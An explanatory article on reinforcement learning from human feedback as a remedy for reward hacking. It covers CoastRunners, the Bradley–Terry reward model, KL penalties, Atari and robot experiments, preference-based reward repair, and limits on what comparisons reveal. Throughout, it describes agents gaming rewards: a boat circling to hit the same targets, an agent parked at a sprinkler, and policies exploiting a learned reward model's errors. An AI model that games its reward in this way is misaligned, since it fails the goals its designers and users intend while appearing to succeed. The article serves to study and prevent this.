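# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a remedy for reward hacking

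## Reward hacking and the idea of learning the reward from people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. People compare two samples of a system's behaviour and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system is then trained to score well on that second model. Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and later to turn language models into assistants. They were motivated partly by reward hacking, a fault in ordinary reinforcement learning in which a system scores highly on the reward its designers gave it without doing what they wanted.

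Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation from its environment and sends back an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the sequence of observations and actions in one run is a trajectory. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward in a run. The designer's purpose affects training only through the reward.

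*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a December 2016 OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that earned a high reward without doing what its designers intended. Most people understand the goal of the boat-racing video game CoastRunners to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect success in the race. The agent it trained steered into an isolated lagoon and circled there, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets as they reappeared. It scored 20% more than human players on average, even though its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track.

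The learning worked, but the *proxy reward* did not match the *intended objective*. The intended objective is what the designers or users want, whether or not anyone has written it down. A proxy reward is any reward that stands in for that objective during training. Here the intended objective was winning the race, and the proxy reward was points. *Reward hacking* is scoring highly on the proxy reward while failing the intended objective.

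That definition doesn't specify how badly a policy must fail, and two formal versions set different standards. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Almost no proxy meets this standard. If every stochastic policy is allowed (every policy that may choose among its actions at random), two rewards that rank policies differently can meet it only if one of them is constant, and a policy can't learn anything from a constant reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts a policy trained on the proxy as hacking if it earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. The result therefore depends on the choice of base policy. The boat in the lagoon is plainly hacking when compared with people who finish the race, but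 this is less clear when it is compared with a boat that drifts about at random and never finishes either.

### Why written rewards leave gaps

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) argues that the same few causes keep producing bad rewards. On this view, reward hacking like that in CoastRunners is more than one team's careless choice of score. The paper's running example is a robot that cleans an office. Designers can reward only what the robot's sensors register. If they reward it for seeing no messes, it can earn the full reward by shutting off its vision. If they reward it for each mess it cleans up, it can make messes to clean.

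Other gaps come from measures that correlate with the goal only until a system optimizes for them. Normally, a cleaning robot that uses more bleach has probably cleaned more. But if the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it can earn the same reward by pouring bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

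A reward can also leave out things the designer never thought to mention. A robot rewarded for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way, because the reward gives the vase no value. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list every kind of damage in advance. Amodei and colleagues class this as a side effect, separate from reward hacking, but the two problems have much the same source. A written reward names a few quantities and gives everything else zero weight, so optimisation will sacrifice any amount of the rest for a small gain in a named quantity.

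RLHF relies on people being able to notice a bad outcome, such as a broken vase, even when they could not have listed every vase in advance. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) observe that users often understand their own goal only implicitly, and they assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. They give yes-or-no questions as an exception, because the answer contains so little to inspect that judging it may be no easier than finding it, although they think evaluation becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation.

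Demonstrations are another way to avoid relying on a written reward, but they require someone who can perform the task. Christiano, Leike and colleagues point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that people cannot easily demonstrate movements for a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. They can still say which of two attempts looks better. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot's backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". Clark and Amodei suggested that a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have kept the boat from going round in circles, but they reported no run that tested this. The 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues tested the general idea on other games and on simulated robots.

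### The training loop

The direct way to use human judgement would be to have a person score everything the agent does. Cost rules this out, since deep reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So people judge a small sample, and a *reward model*, which is a model trained on raters' choices to give a score to any behaviour, judges the rest. The procedure then runs as a loop:

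1. The current policy acts and produces trajectories or, in a language model, answers to prompts.
2. Raters compare samples of this behaviour. In the work of Christiano and colleagues they saw two video clips of one to two seconds each and chose the better, called a tie, or declared the clips incomparable, in which case the pair did not enter the data.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.
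4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise its score from the reward model.
5. The changed policy supplies new samples, and the loop returns to the raters.

Raters are asked to compare outputs because people find it hard to score them consistently. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores on an absolute scale, while on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores. They also explain why new comparisons must be collected as the policy changes. A reward model trained only on the original policy's text must later score text from a policy that writes quite differently, and its training gives it little guidance on such text. In their runs with continuing data collection, they therefore trained the reward model once before reinforcement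 learning began and 19 more times during it.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which OpenAI used to fine-tune its language model GPT-3 by supervised learning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts. The final stage, reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, used only the reward model's scores and no human labels. The developers could repeat the last two stages, but most of their comparisons came from the supervised policies and only some from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Much of the text the reward model scored therefore came from a policy that had supplied little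 of its training data.

### From choices to scores

A choice between two samples says which is better and nothing about by how much. To get numbers out of choices, RLHF relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring sample A to sample B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

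For a video clip, r(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards at each step; for a language model, it is a single score for the whole answer, given the prompt. If the rewards for A and B are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one will beat the other.

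Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the raters' actual choices probable. The usual measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, which for each comparison takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice:

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

For the pair whose scores differ by 1, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31, if the rater picks the higher-scoring sample. If the rater picks the other one, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together, eventually reversing their order if raters keep making that choice. If many raters see this pair and 73% choose the higher-scoring sample, the average loss is lowest when the scores differ by 1. Training on either-or choices therefore yields distances between samples as well as an order, but it infers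 those distances from how much the raters disagree.

The model therefore predicts frequent disagreement. Two raters who choose independently on that pair would agree only about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Some disagreement is error, which the formula handles poorly. It drives the chance of a "wrong" choice towards zero as the gap in reward grows, but a tired or careless rater can make mistakes however large the gap is. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which keeps the predicted preference from exceeding 95% at any difference in reward.

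Adding 5 to every score changes none of these probabilities. Comparisons can therefore identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Developers set the zero point by convention. For InstructGPT, they shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

### Training the policy on the learned reward

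With a reward model in place, the rest is reinforcement learning with one addition. For language models the standard objective is to find the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

with the second term, like the first, averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected learned reward. It takes a prompt x from the collection D, lets the policy write an answer y, reads off the reward model's score r(x, y) and averages over many such draws. The second term is a charge for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, which is usually the model as it stood before this stage. The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the trained policy's distribution of outputs has moved from the reference policy's:

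$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree exactly, and it grows as the trained policy concentrates on answers that the reference policy rarely gave. The coefficient β sets how much each unit of divergence reduces the reward.

An example with two possible answers shows how the KL penalty can outweigh a gain in reward. The reference policy gives each answer half the time, and the reward model scores the first answer 1 and the second 0. A new policy that gives the first answer 90% of the time raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37, and the penalty is β times that. At β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.04, much smaller than the gain.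 At β = 2 it is about 0.74, so the new policy does worse overall than the reference policy. One reason Ziegler and colleagues gave for including the penalty is that it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid.

### Where the specification problem goes

Leike and colleagues describe the approach as separating *what* to achieve, which the reward model learns from people, from *how* to achieve it, which reinforcement learning works out. They hoped it would deal with every problem of misspecified goals, since an agent with the correct reward function would have no reason to game it. They said this depends on the assumption that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. RLHF moves the problem of specifying the goal into the reward model but does not remove it, since the reward model is still a proxy reward, learned rather than written.

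A little algebra shows what depends on that accuracy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the proxy gap Δ as the true reward r* minus the proxy reward, for a given prompt and answer. The expected learned reward is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r\,] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r^{*}\,] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,\Delta\,]$$

Training can raise the left-hand side by finding better answers or by finding answers that the reward model overrates, for which Δ is negative. The objective does not distinguish between the two, and neither does its KL term, which penalises a given shift equally whether the gain came from quality or from error. The policy is therefore trained on the reward model's mistakes as well as its correct judgements, and it moves towards answers that the model overrates and away from those it underrates.

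Before RLHF had any large success, researchers had warned that a learned reward could also be hacked. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a learned reward over a high-dimensional space may be open to hacking if it takes pathologically high values along even one dimension. Clark and Amodei similarly warned in the CoastRunners post that rewards a neural network extrapolates from other games could have "unnatural" regions of high reward that correspond to no reasonable goal.

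For example, suppose raters had judged the boat from clips of one or two seconds, the length that Christiano and colleagues used. A rater who saw the boat hit a target could not tell that it had hit the same target half a minute earlier. Nor could the reward model, if it scored only the last four observations, as Christiano and colleagues' model did for Atari games. Unless the fire put the raters off, the learned reward could well have favoured hitting targets, and the policy would have steered the boat back to the lagoon.

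## Tasks where human comparisons replaced or repaired a faulty reward

Christiano and colleagues tested whether human comparisons can replace a written reward, using robot simulations and Atari games that already had one. They hid that reward from the agent, which learned only from raters' choices, and then scored the agent on the hidden reward. A *gold reward* is a trusted score that stands in for the intended objective in evaluation but is hidden from training.

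To hide the reward, the researchers had to remove clues about it from the tasks. In the standard robot tasks, a run ends when the robot falls over, which gives the agent information about the goal. The researchers replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn, and they blacked out the on-screen score in the Atari games.

The raters were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and chose the clip "in which better things happen", based only on what they could see. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they were told to prefer clips in which the robot's centre moved to the right and to break ties by its height. Before rating the Atari games, contractors played for five minutes. A comparison took three to five seconds, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People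 judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

On the eight robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on the real reward. The researchers also tested synthetic comparisons, which a program generated from the real reward. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human comparisons did better, apparently because the instructions asked raters to prefer a robot standing upright. The real reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. Each result with human raters comes from a single run, and one of the researchers did the rating on two of the tasks.

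The Atari results were more mixed. With synthetic comparisons, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, and reached a similar level more slowly on Seaquest and Q\*bert. On Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a great deal but never matched it. Training on 5,500 human comparisons per game usually worked about as well as training on the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. On Q\*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to follow. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human comparisons did better than those trained on the game's own score. An agent that explores at random rarely manages to pass another car, so it learns little from the score, whereas raters gave credit for any progress towards passing.

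These tests show that comparisons can replace a reward that already works, which is a weaker result than fixing a reward that agents hack. The backflip is closer to the case RLHF was meant for, since the standard Hopper task has no reward for it. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, Hopper could flip backwards, land upright and repeat. OpenAI also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip, based on the robot's backward roll, height and motion. The robot trained with that reward also flipped, but OpenAI judged its movement much less elegant. With about 1,300 comparisons, the same method taught an Enduro agent to stay level with the other cars, although the game's score rewards passing them.

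DeepMind (2017) said that people without technical experience could use the method, and that as little as 30 minutes of their feedback could teach behaviours such as backflips. In the experiments Christiano and colleagues reported, however, the researchers themselves supplied the comparisons for the backflip and the other new behaviours. The contractors' results are all from tasks that had a known reward.

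### Adding demonstrations to comparisons

Raters can only compare behavior that the agent has produced. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game with few rewards, an untrained agent almost never scores, so in most pairs of clips neither one shows any progress. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, addressed this by having people show the agent what to do before judging its behavior.

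"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" used nine Atari games, including three that are hard to explore (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye). An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game. The agent first learned to imitate these recordings, then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. The demonstrations stayed in its training data throughout. The total number of comparisons was 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133, and in most experiments they were synthetic.

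The paper reports that combining demonstrations with human comparisons beat pure imitation in eight of the nine games, all but Private Eye, although its abstract counts only seven. In six games, the combination won with every number of comparisons tested. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons without demonstrations made no progress. In Q\*bert, demonstrations with the smallest set of comparisons did better than the full 6,800 comparisons without demonstrations.

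Adding comparisons to imitation made the agent much worse at Private Eye. Points are rare in this game, so most comparisons end in a tie and give the reward model little information. The poor learned reward probably then led the agent to abandon play that it had copied successfully. Ibarz and colleagues addressed this by automatically pairing each clip from the agent's early play with a random clip from the demonstrations and labelling the demonstration as better. The agent then averaged 52,000 points, more than the same algorithm earned when trained on the game's score. In Breakout, the automatic labels made the agent worse because the tester's demonstrations were poor.

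The average scores below are for agents trained with demonstrations, 6,800 synthetic comparisons and the automatic labels. The agents in the third column learned from the same demonstrations and the game's real score.

| Game | Learned reward | Real game score as reward | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 38 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
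| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |

Training on the learned reward beat training on the real score in two of nine games, a respectable result given how little reward information the comparisons carried, but it fell far short in Seaquest. In that game, the player commands a submarine that must surface for air, and the agent never learned to do so. It could earn more by staying down and shooting than it lost when the game ended. The reward model also failed to learn from comparisons how much more the game gives for bringing rescued divers to the surface than for shooting enemies.

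When Ibarz and colleagues replaced the synthetic comparisons with human ones, performance improved only on Beamrider. It changed little on most games but got clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, partly because the raters had encouraged behavior that the game score did not reward.

### Keeping the written reward and correcting it

Learning a reward from scratch discards whatever the designer got right. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Human Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) observe that a hacked reward may be wrong about only a few situations. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the hand-written reward and uses comparisons to learn a correction. They tested it in four simulations with rewards that agents were already known to hack, which makes this a more direct test of RLHF as a remedy than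 the Atari work.

| Simulation | Intended objective | What the written reward favours | Resulting hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Set COVID-19 restrictions that balance health, economic and political costs | Health and the economy, ignoring the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdown even when infections are low |
| Glucose | Give insulin so that a patient with type 1 diabetes stays healthy | Low spending on insulin and hospital visits | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
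| Traffic | Merge self-driving cars onto a highway so that everyone's journey is short | High average speed | The cars block the on-ramp, so highway traffic flows freely |
| Tomato gridworld | Water every tomato on a small grid | Tomatoes that look watered | The agent stays at a sprinkler that makes all of them look watered |

PBRR gives each step of behaviour the reward

$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

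where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the state that follows. The hand-written reward r_proxy never changes. The correction g is a neural network, set to zero at the start.

Each round of training then starts by using reinforcement learning to train a policy on the current repaired reward. The researchers run this policy and a fixed reference policy, and a rater compares trajectories from the two. The researchers then refit g to all the comparisons so far and begin the next round. The reference policy can be quite poor. In the pandemic task it imitated strategies that governments had used, and in the gridworld it had learned to water only some of the tomatoes.

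The reference policy is included so that raters see behaviour other than the hack. *Residual reward modelling*, an earlier method, also learns a correction but compares the current policy's trajectories with one another. In the gridworld, its agent headed straight for the sprinkler in every run, passing a few tomatoes on the way. Raters preferred the runs that watered more of these, so the correction raised the reward for that one corner of the grid, and the agent never visited the tomatoes elsewhere.

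### The three-part loss

A comparison that contradicts the written reward can be explained in two ways. Either the reward overrated the rejected trajectory or it underrated the preferred one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that overrating is the usual fault, since most known cases of reward hacking involve behaviour that earns more than it should. They build the assumption into the loss used to fit g:

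$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}^{+} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}^{-}$$

- **L_pref** is the cross-entropy loss of ordinary RLHF, applied to the repaired reward. It pushes the repaired reward to agree with the rater.
- **L⁺** covers the pairs that the written reward already ranks as the rater does. It averages g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)², where g(τ) is the total correction along trajectory τ, and so discourages changes to a reward that was right.
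- **L⁻** covers the pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly. It averages g(τ)² over the preferred trajectories only. Raising the preferred trajectory's reward therefore incurs a cost, while lowering the rejected one's does not.

To see why L⁻ matters, suppose an agent makes a single choice among four actions. The written reward gives A 10, B 3, C 1 and D 5, which is correct except that A should be 0. The first policy picks A, the reference policy picks B, and the rater prefers B. Cross-entropy alone lowers A's reward and raises B's by equal amounts. By the time they meet at 6.5, B has overtaken D. The next policy then picks B, as the reference policy does, so no later comparison can show that D is better. With a strong L⁻ term, almost the whole correction falls on A, which drops below 3. D then has the highest reward, so the agent reaches the best policy after a single comparison.

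The same thing happened in the gridworld when the researchers removed L⁺ and L⁻. The reward for the tomatoes that the reference policy visited kept growing, and the agent ignored the rest.

PBRR can also stop too early. If C were really worth 9 but the written reward gave it 1, the second policy would pick D and the rater would prefer D to B. The written reward already ranks that pair correctly, so PBRR would make no further correction and the agent would never try C. To limit the damage when the assumption is wrong, the researchers set both weights to 10 divided by the number of pairs that the written reward ranks correctly, so the two extra terms count for less as such pairs accumulate.

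### Repair compared with learning from scratch

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with five other methods. The first was RLHF from scratch, following Christiano and colleagues, which trained several reward models and collected preferences on the pairs where they disagreed most. To make the comparison fairer, this method could also use trajectories from the reference policy. The second trained on the uncorrected written reward with a penalty for departing from the reference policy's behaviour. The third learned a reward from scratch and added such a penalty. The last two were residual reward modelling with and without the penalty.

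They reported each policy's gold return J on a common scale:

$$\text{scaled return} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here π_gold is a policy trained directly on the gold reward. The reference policy scores 0 and π_gold scores 1. A negative value means the policy does worse than the reference policy, and the researchers cut off values below −1.

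PBRR finished above 0 in all four simulations and came close to 1. After two rounds of correction, it was well ahead of every other method in the pandemic, glucose and gridworld simulations, and level with RLHF from scratch in traffic. By the end, it had matched or beaten every other method in all four simulations. The main comparison used only three independent runs per method, so the researchers added six more. In every simulation except traffic, PBRR's lead over every other method that used comparisons was statistically significant in at least one round across the nine runs. None of those methods was significantly better than PBRR once comparisons had begun.

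RLHF from scratch sometimes reached the same level, but its scores rose and fell as more comparisons arrived. After 1,800 comparisons in the gridworld, many of which favored the run that visited more tomatoes, it had learned to reward every entry into a tomato's square. The gold reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. The agent settled on one square and stayed there collecting reward, much as the CoastRunners boat circled its lagoon. RLHF had produced this faulty reward from comparisons that correctly reflected the goal.

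PBRR avoided this error because the written reward already contained the right rule for tomatoes and was wrong only about the sprinkler. The method therefore depends on starting with a useful reward. When the researchers replaced the written reward with a randomly initialised network, PBRR did not come close to the best policy in the gridworld, and they suggest that learning from scratch is probably better in such cases. PBRR can still help when the written reward is badly wrong. In the glucose simulation, the written reward penalises good treatment for being expensive, which breaks the assumption that faulty rewards are too high rather than too low, but PBRR still did better than the alternatives.

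### How far the repair results reach

These experiments used simulated preferences instead of human ones, sampled from the Bradley–Terry model using the gold reward. The simulated raters therefore made random errors but did not systematically misunderstand the goal. In the gridworld, PBRR did worse when the researchers doubled this noise, so that a pair previously labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly 75% of the time.

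Real raters would also have a lot of work to do. PBRR needed fewer comparisons than competing methods, but each round still took 361 in the traffic simulation and the gridworld, and 6,241 in the pandemic simulation. A single pandemic round used almost as many comparisons as Ibarz and colleagues' largest budget for a whole game. Each pandemic comparison also covered a complete run of 192 steps, whereas the Atari raters watched clips of under two seconds. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that paying experts for this many judgements would have been prohibitively expensive.

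They also prove that, under certain assumptions, once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof uses *regret*, meaning how far the choices in a trajectory fall short of the best possible ones. A policy that is optimal for the repaired reward has no regret under that reward. The proof assumes that the repaired reward fits every comparison, so the rater must have found each of the policy's trajectories at least as good as each of the reference policy's. It also assumes that raters judge by regret, never make mistakes, and compare every pair of trajectories that the two policies could produce. The experiments met none of these conditions on the raters, because they used noisy labels, based on total reward, for a sample of trajectories.

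The guarantee rules out hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it, with the reference policy as the base policy. The guarantee is weaker when the reference policy is worse. PBRR worked about as well in the experiments with a randomly initialised reference policy, but a guarantee of doing no worse than such a policy offers little assurance. A separate theorem limits total regret during training, but it applies to a version of PBRR with an extra exploration step that the researchers left out of the four simulations.

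A repaired reward may also work only for a limited amount of training. The researchers trained new policies from scratch on the finished rewards. At the original training length, these policies were close to the best achievable in the pandemic, glucose and traffic simulations. Longer training improved the pandemic policy further, but much longer training eventually made the glucose policy worse. The researchers advise training a new policy for only as many steps as the repair took. The corrected reward is still a proxy, and the comparisons had tested it only against behaviour that policies reached within that many steps.

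### What the successful tests had in common

In these tasks, raters could see what they needed to judge. The standard robot rewards penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints, which don't show up in a video. Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties before testing their method, so raters didn't have to judge something they couldn't see. The simulated raters for PBRR had an even easier job because they used the full gold return, which included the political cost of a lockdown. A person looking at the record of a pandemic would have to estimate that cost. An agent may also appear to succeed when it hasn't, even on a task that seems easy to watch.

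The comparisons also kept up with the agent's changing behaviour, since examples of each new way it found to earn reward could reach the raters in a later batch. Agents exploited errors in the learned reward when Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, and when Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on a finished reward model. PBRR also used the current policy's behaviour, but benefited from comparing it with other behaviour. When half of the comparisons were between two runs of the current policy, PBRR generally learned less efficiently and less steadily, though it eventually reached a higher score in the pandemic simulation.

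Most of these experiments had a gold reward to check the result against. Without one, a developer using RLHF from scratch on the gridworld would have had trouble telling a good round from the round in which the agent sat on a single tomato, since the learned reward would be high in both. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the less stable methods impractical for this reason. Besides scoring their own results with the gold reward, they chose network sizes and learning rates using trajectories from a policy trained on it. The backflip had no gold reward, and the researchers judged it by watching the robot.

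## What raters' choices reveal about the goal, and when they mislead

Comparisons cannot fully determine the reward, even if a developer collects unlimited comparisons from raters who see everything the agent does and choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Some different rewards would still produce identical choices. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards these are and when the ambiguity matters. It does not harm a policy if all the rewards that fit the choices have the same best policies.

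### What perfect comparisons settle

The Bradley–Terry model converts how often raters choose one clip over another into a difference in reward, so what their choices reveal depends on which clips they can compare. If raters could compare clips of any length, they could compare a single step with an empty clip, whose reward is 0. Their choices would then determine the exact reward of every step that can occur, leaving only the rewards of impossible steps unknown.

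Raters usually compare clips of equal length, so adding 1 to the reward for every step raises both clips' total rewards by the same amount and doesn't change which one raters prefer. The change is harmless if all runs last equally long. But if a run can end early, a bonus on every step encourages the agent to prolong the run, while a penalty encourages it to finish quickly, even by falling over.

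Comparisons of complete runs leave a different gap, because reward can move from one step to another without changing a run's total. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, and let γ be the discount rate, a factor below 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. The change

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

has the name *potential shaping*. Take a run with two steps, from a start to a midpoint to an end, with Φ equal to 10 at the midpoint and 0 elsewhere, and γ equal to 0.9. The first step gains 9. The second loses 10, which counts as 9 because it comes a step later, so the total stays the same. Raters who compare complete runs can't detect such a change as long as Φ has the same value at every starting state. Fortunately they don't need to, since potential shaping never changes which policies are best.

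Raters who never made a mistake would tell the developer less than raters who sometimes do. Suppose outcome A is worth 0, B is worth 1 and C is worth either 2 or 10. An agent can take B for certain, or accept a 20% chance of C and otherwise get A. The gamble is worth 0.4 on average if C is worth 2, and 2 if C is worth 10, so the agent should gamble only if C is worth 10. Flawless raters would rank C above B and B above A in both cases. Bradley–Terry raters, who make more mistakes when outcomes are closer in value, would pick C over B 73% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second. Skalse and colleagues therefore find that error-free comparisons may not be enough to identify the best policy when outcomes depend on chance, although raters could provide most of the missing information by comparing gambles directly.

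That advantage depends on raters making the kind of mistakes the model assumes. Suppose C is worth 10, but raters answer at random 10% of the time and the developer doesn't allow for this. The best-fitting scores are then about 0 for A, 0.8 for B and 3.4 for C. The order is right, but the gamble looks worth only 0.7, less than the 0.8 for a guaranteed B, so the agent turns it down. More data from the same raters would not correct the error.

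The ideal results also assume that the agent stays in the environment where people judged it. If raters watched a delivery robot in a building without stairs, their choices don't show how they would judge driving off a staircase, and the reward there is whatever the reward model extrapolates. Demonstrations can leave much more uncertainty about the reward than comparisons do. For example, an action might lead to outcome X half the time and Y the other half. An expert who takes it reveals something about the average value of the two outcomes, but X could be worth 4 and Y worth 0, or the reverse. In a new building where the action always leads to X, the agent should take it under the first reward and avoid it under the second. A rater who compares runs sees whether X or Y happened, so comparisons can show which outcome is worth more.

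### Choosing by decisions instead of reward

Many clips end before showing the benefit of the agent's behaviour. For example, a robot that has to leave a room loses 1 point for every step, and the run ends at the door. One clip shows a step towards the door, and another shows a step away from it. Both contain a reward of −1, so the usual model predicts that raters will split evenly, but real people would mostly choose the step towards the door.

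*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that raters judge a clip by its regret, which is how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. The step towards the door has a regret of 0. Standing still has a regret of 1 because it wastes a step, and stepping away has a regret of 2 because the robot must also walk back.

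Suppose raters choose by regret, but the developer fits a reward as though they had compared the total points in each clip. The fit gives 0 for a step towards the door, −1 for standing still and −2 for a step away. A policy trained on these numbers still leaves the room. But adding the same number to every step's reward doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length, so 2, 1 and 0 fit just as well. With those numbers, the robot can earn a point per step indefinitely by standing still, so the trained policy never leaves the room, even though the raters judged sensibly.

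Knox and colleagues prove that if raters choose by regret, and the reward is fitted on that assumption, unlimited comparisons identify the best policies. The summed-reward model lacks this guarantee in several common settings, even when raters do add up rewards. (Skalse and colleagues could prove more, partly because they allow raters to compare clips of different lengths.) Regret also predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, and fitting rewards to human comparisons with the regret model produced better policies. Knox and colleagues left tests with deep networks to later work. Such tests would be laborious because calculating regret requires knowing the best policy for each candidate reward.

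Comparing complete runs avoids part of the problem. If two runs start in the same state and chance plays no part, the one with less regret also has more reward, so it doesn't matter whether a rater judges by regret or by reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used complete runs in their reward-repair method to limit errors from a wrong model of raters' choices.

### One score for raters who disagree

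The discussion so far has assumed one kind of rater, but reward models usually learn from many people's pooled choices and give each answer a single score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater was.

Suppose 100 raters compare three answers, A, B and C, and see every pair equally often. Sixty of them prefer A to B and B to C. The other forty prefer B to C and C to A. The pooled data then look like this:

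| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 120 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 140 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 40 |

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices scores B at about 1.55, A at about 1.24 and C at 0. B ranks first even though 60% of raters prefer A to B, because everyone prefers B to C. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary preference learning follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others.

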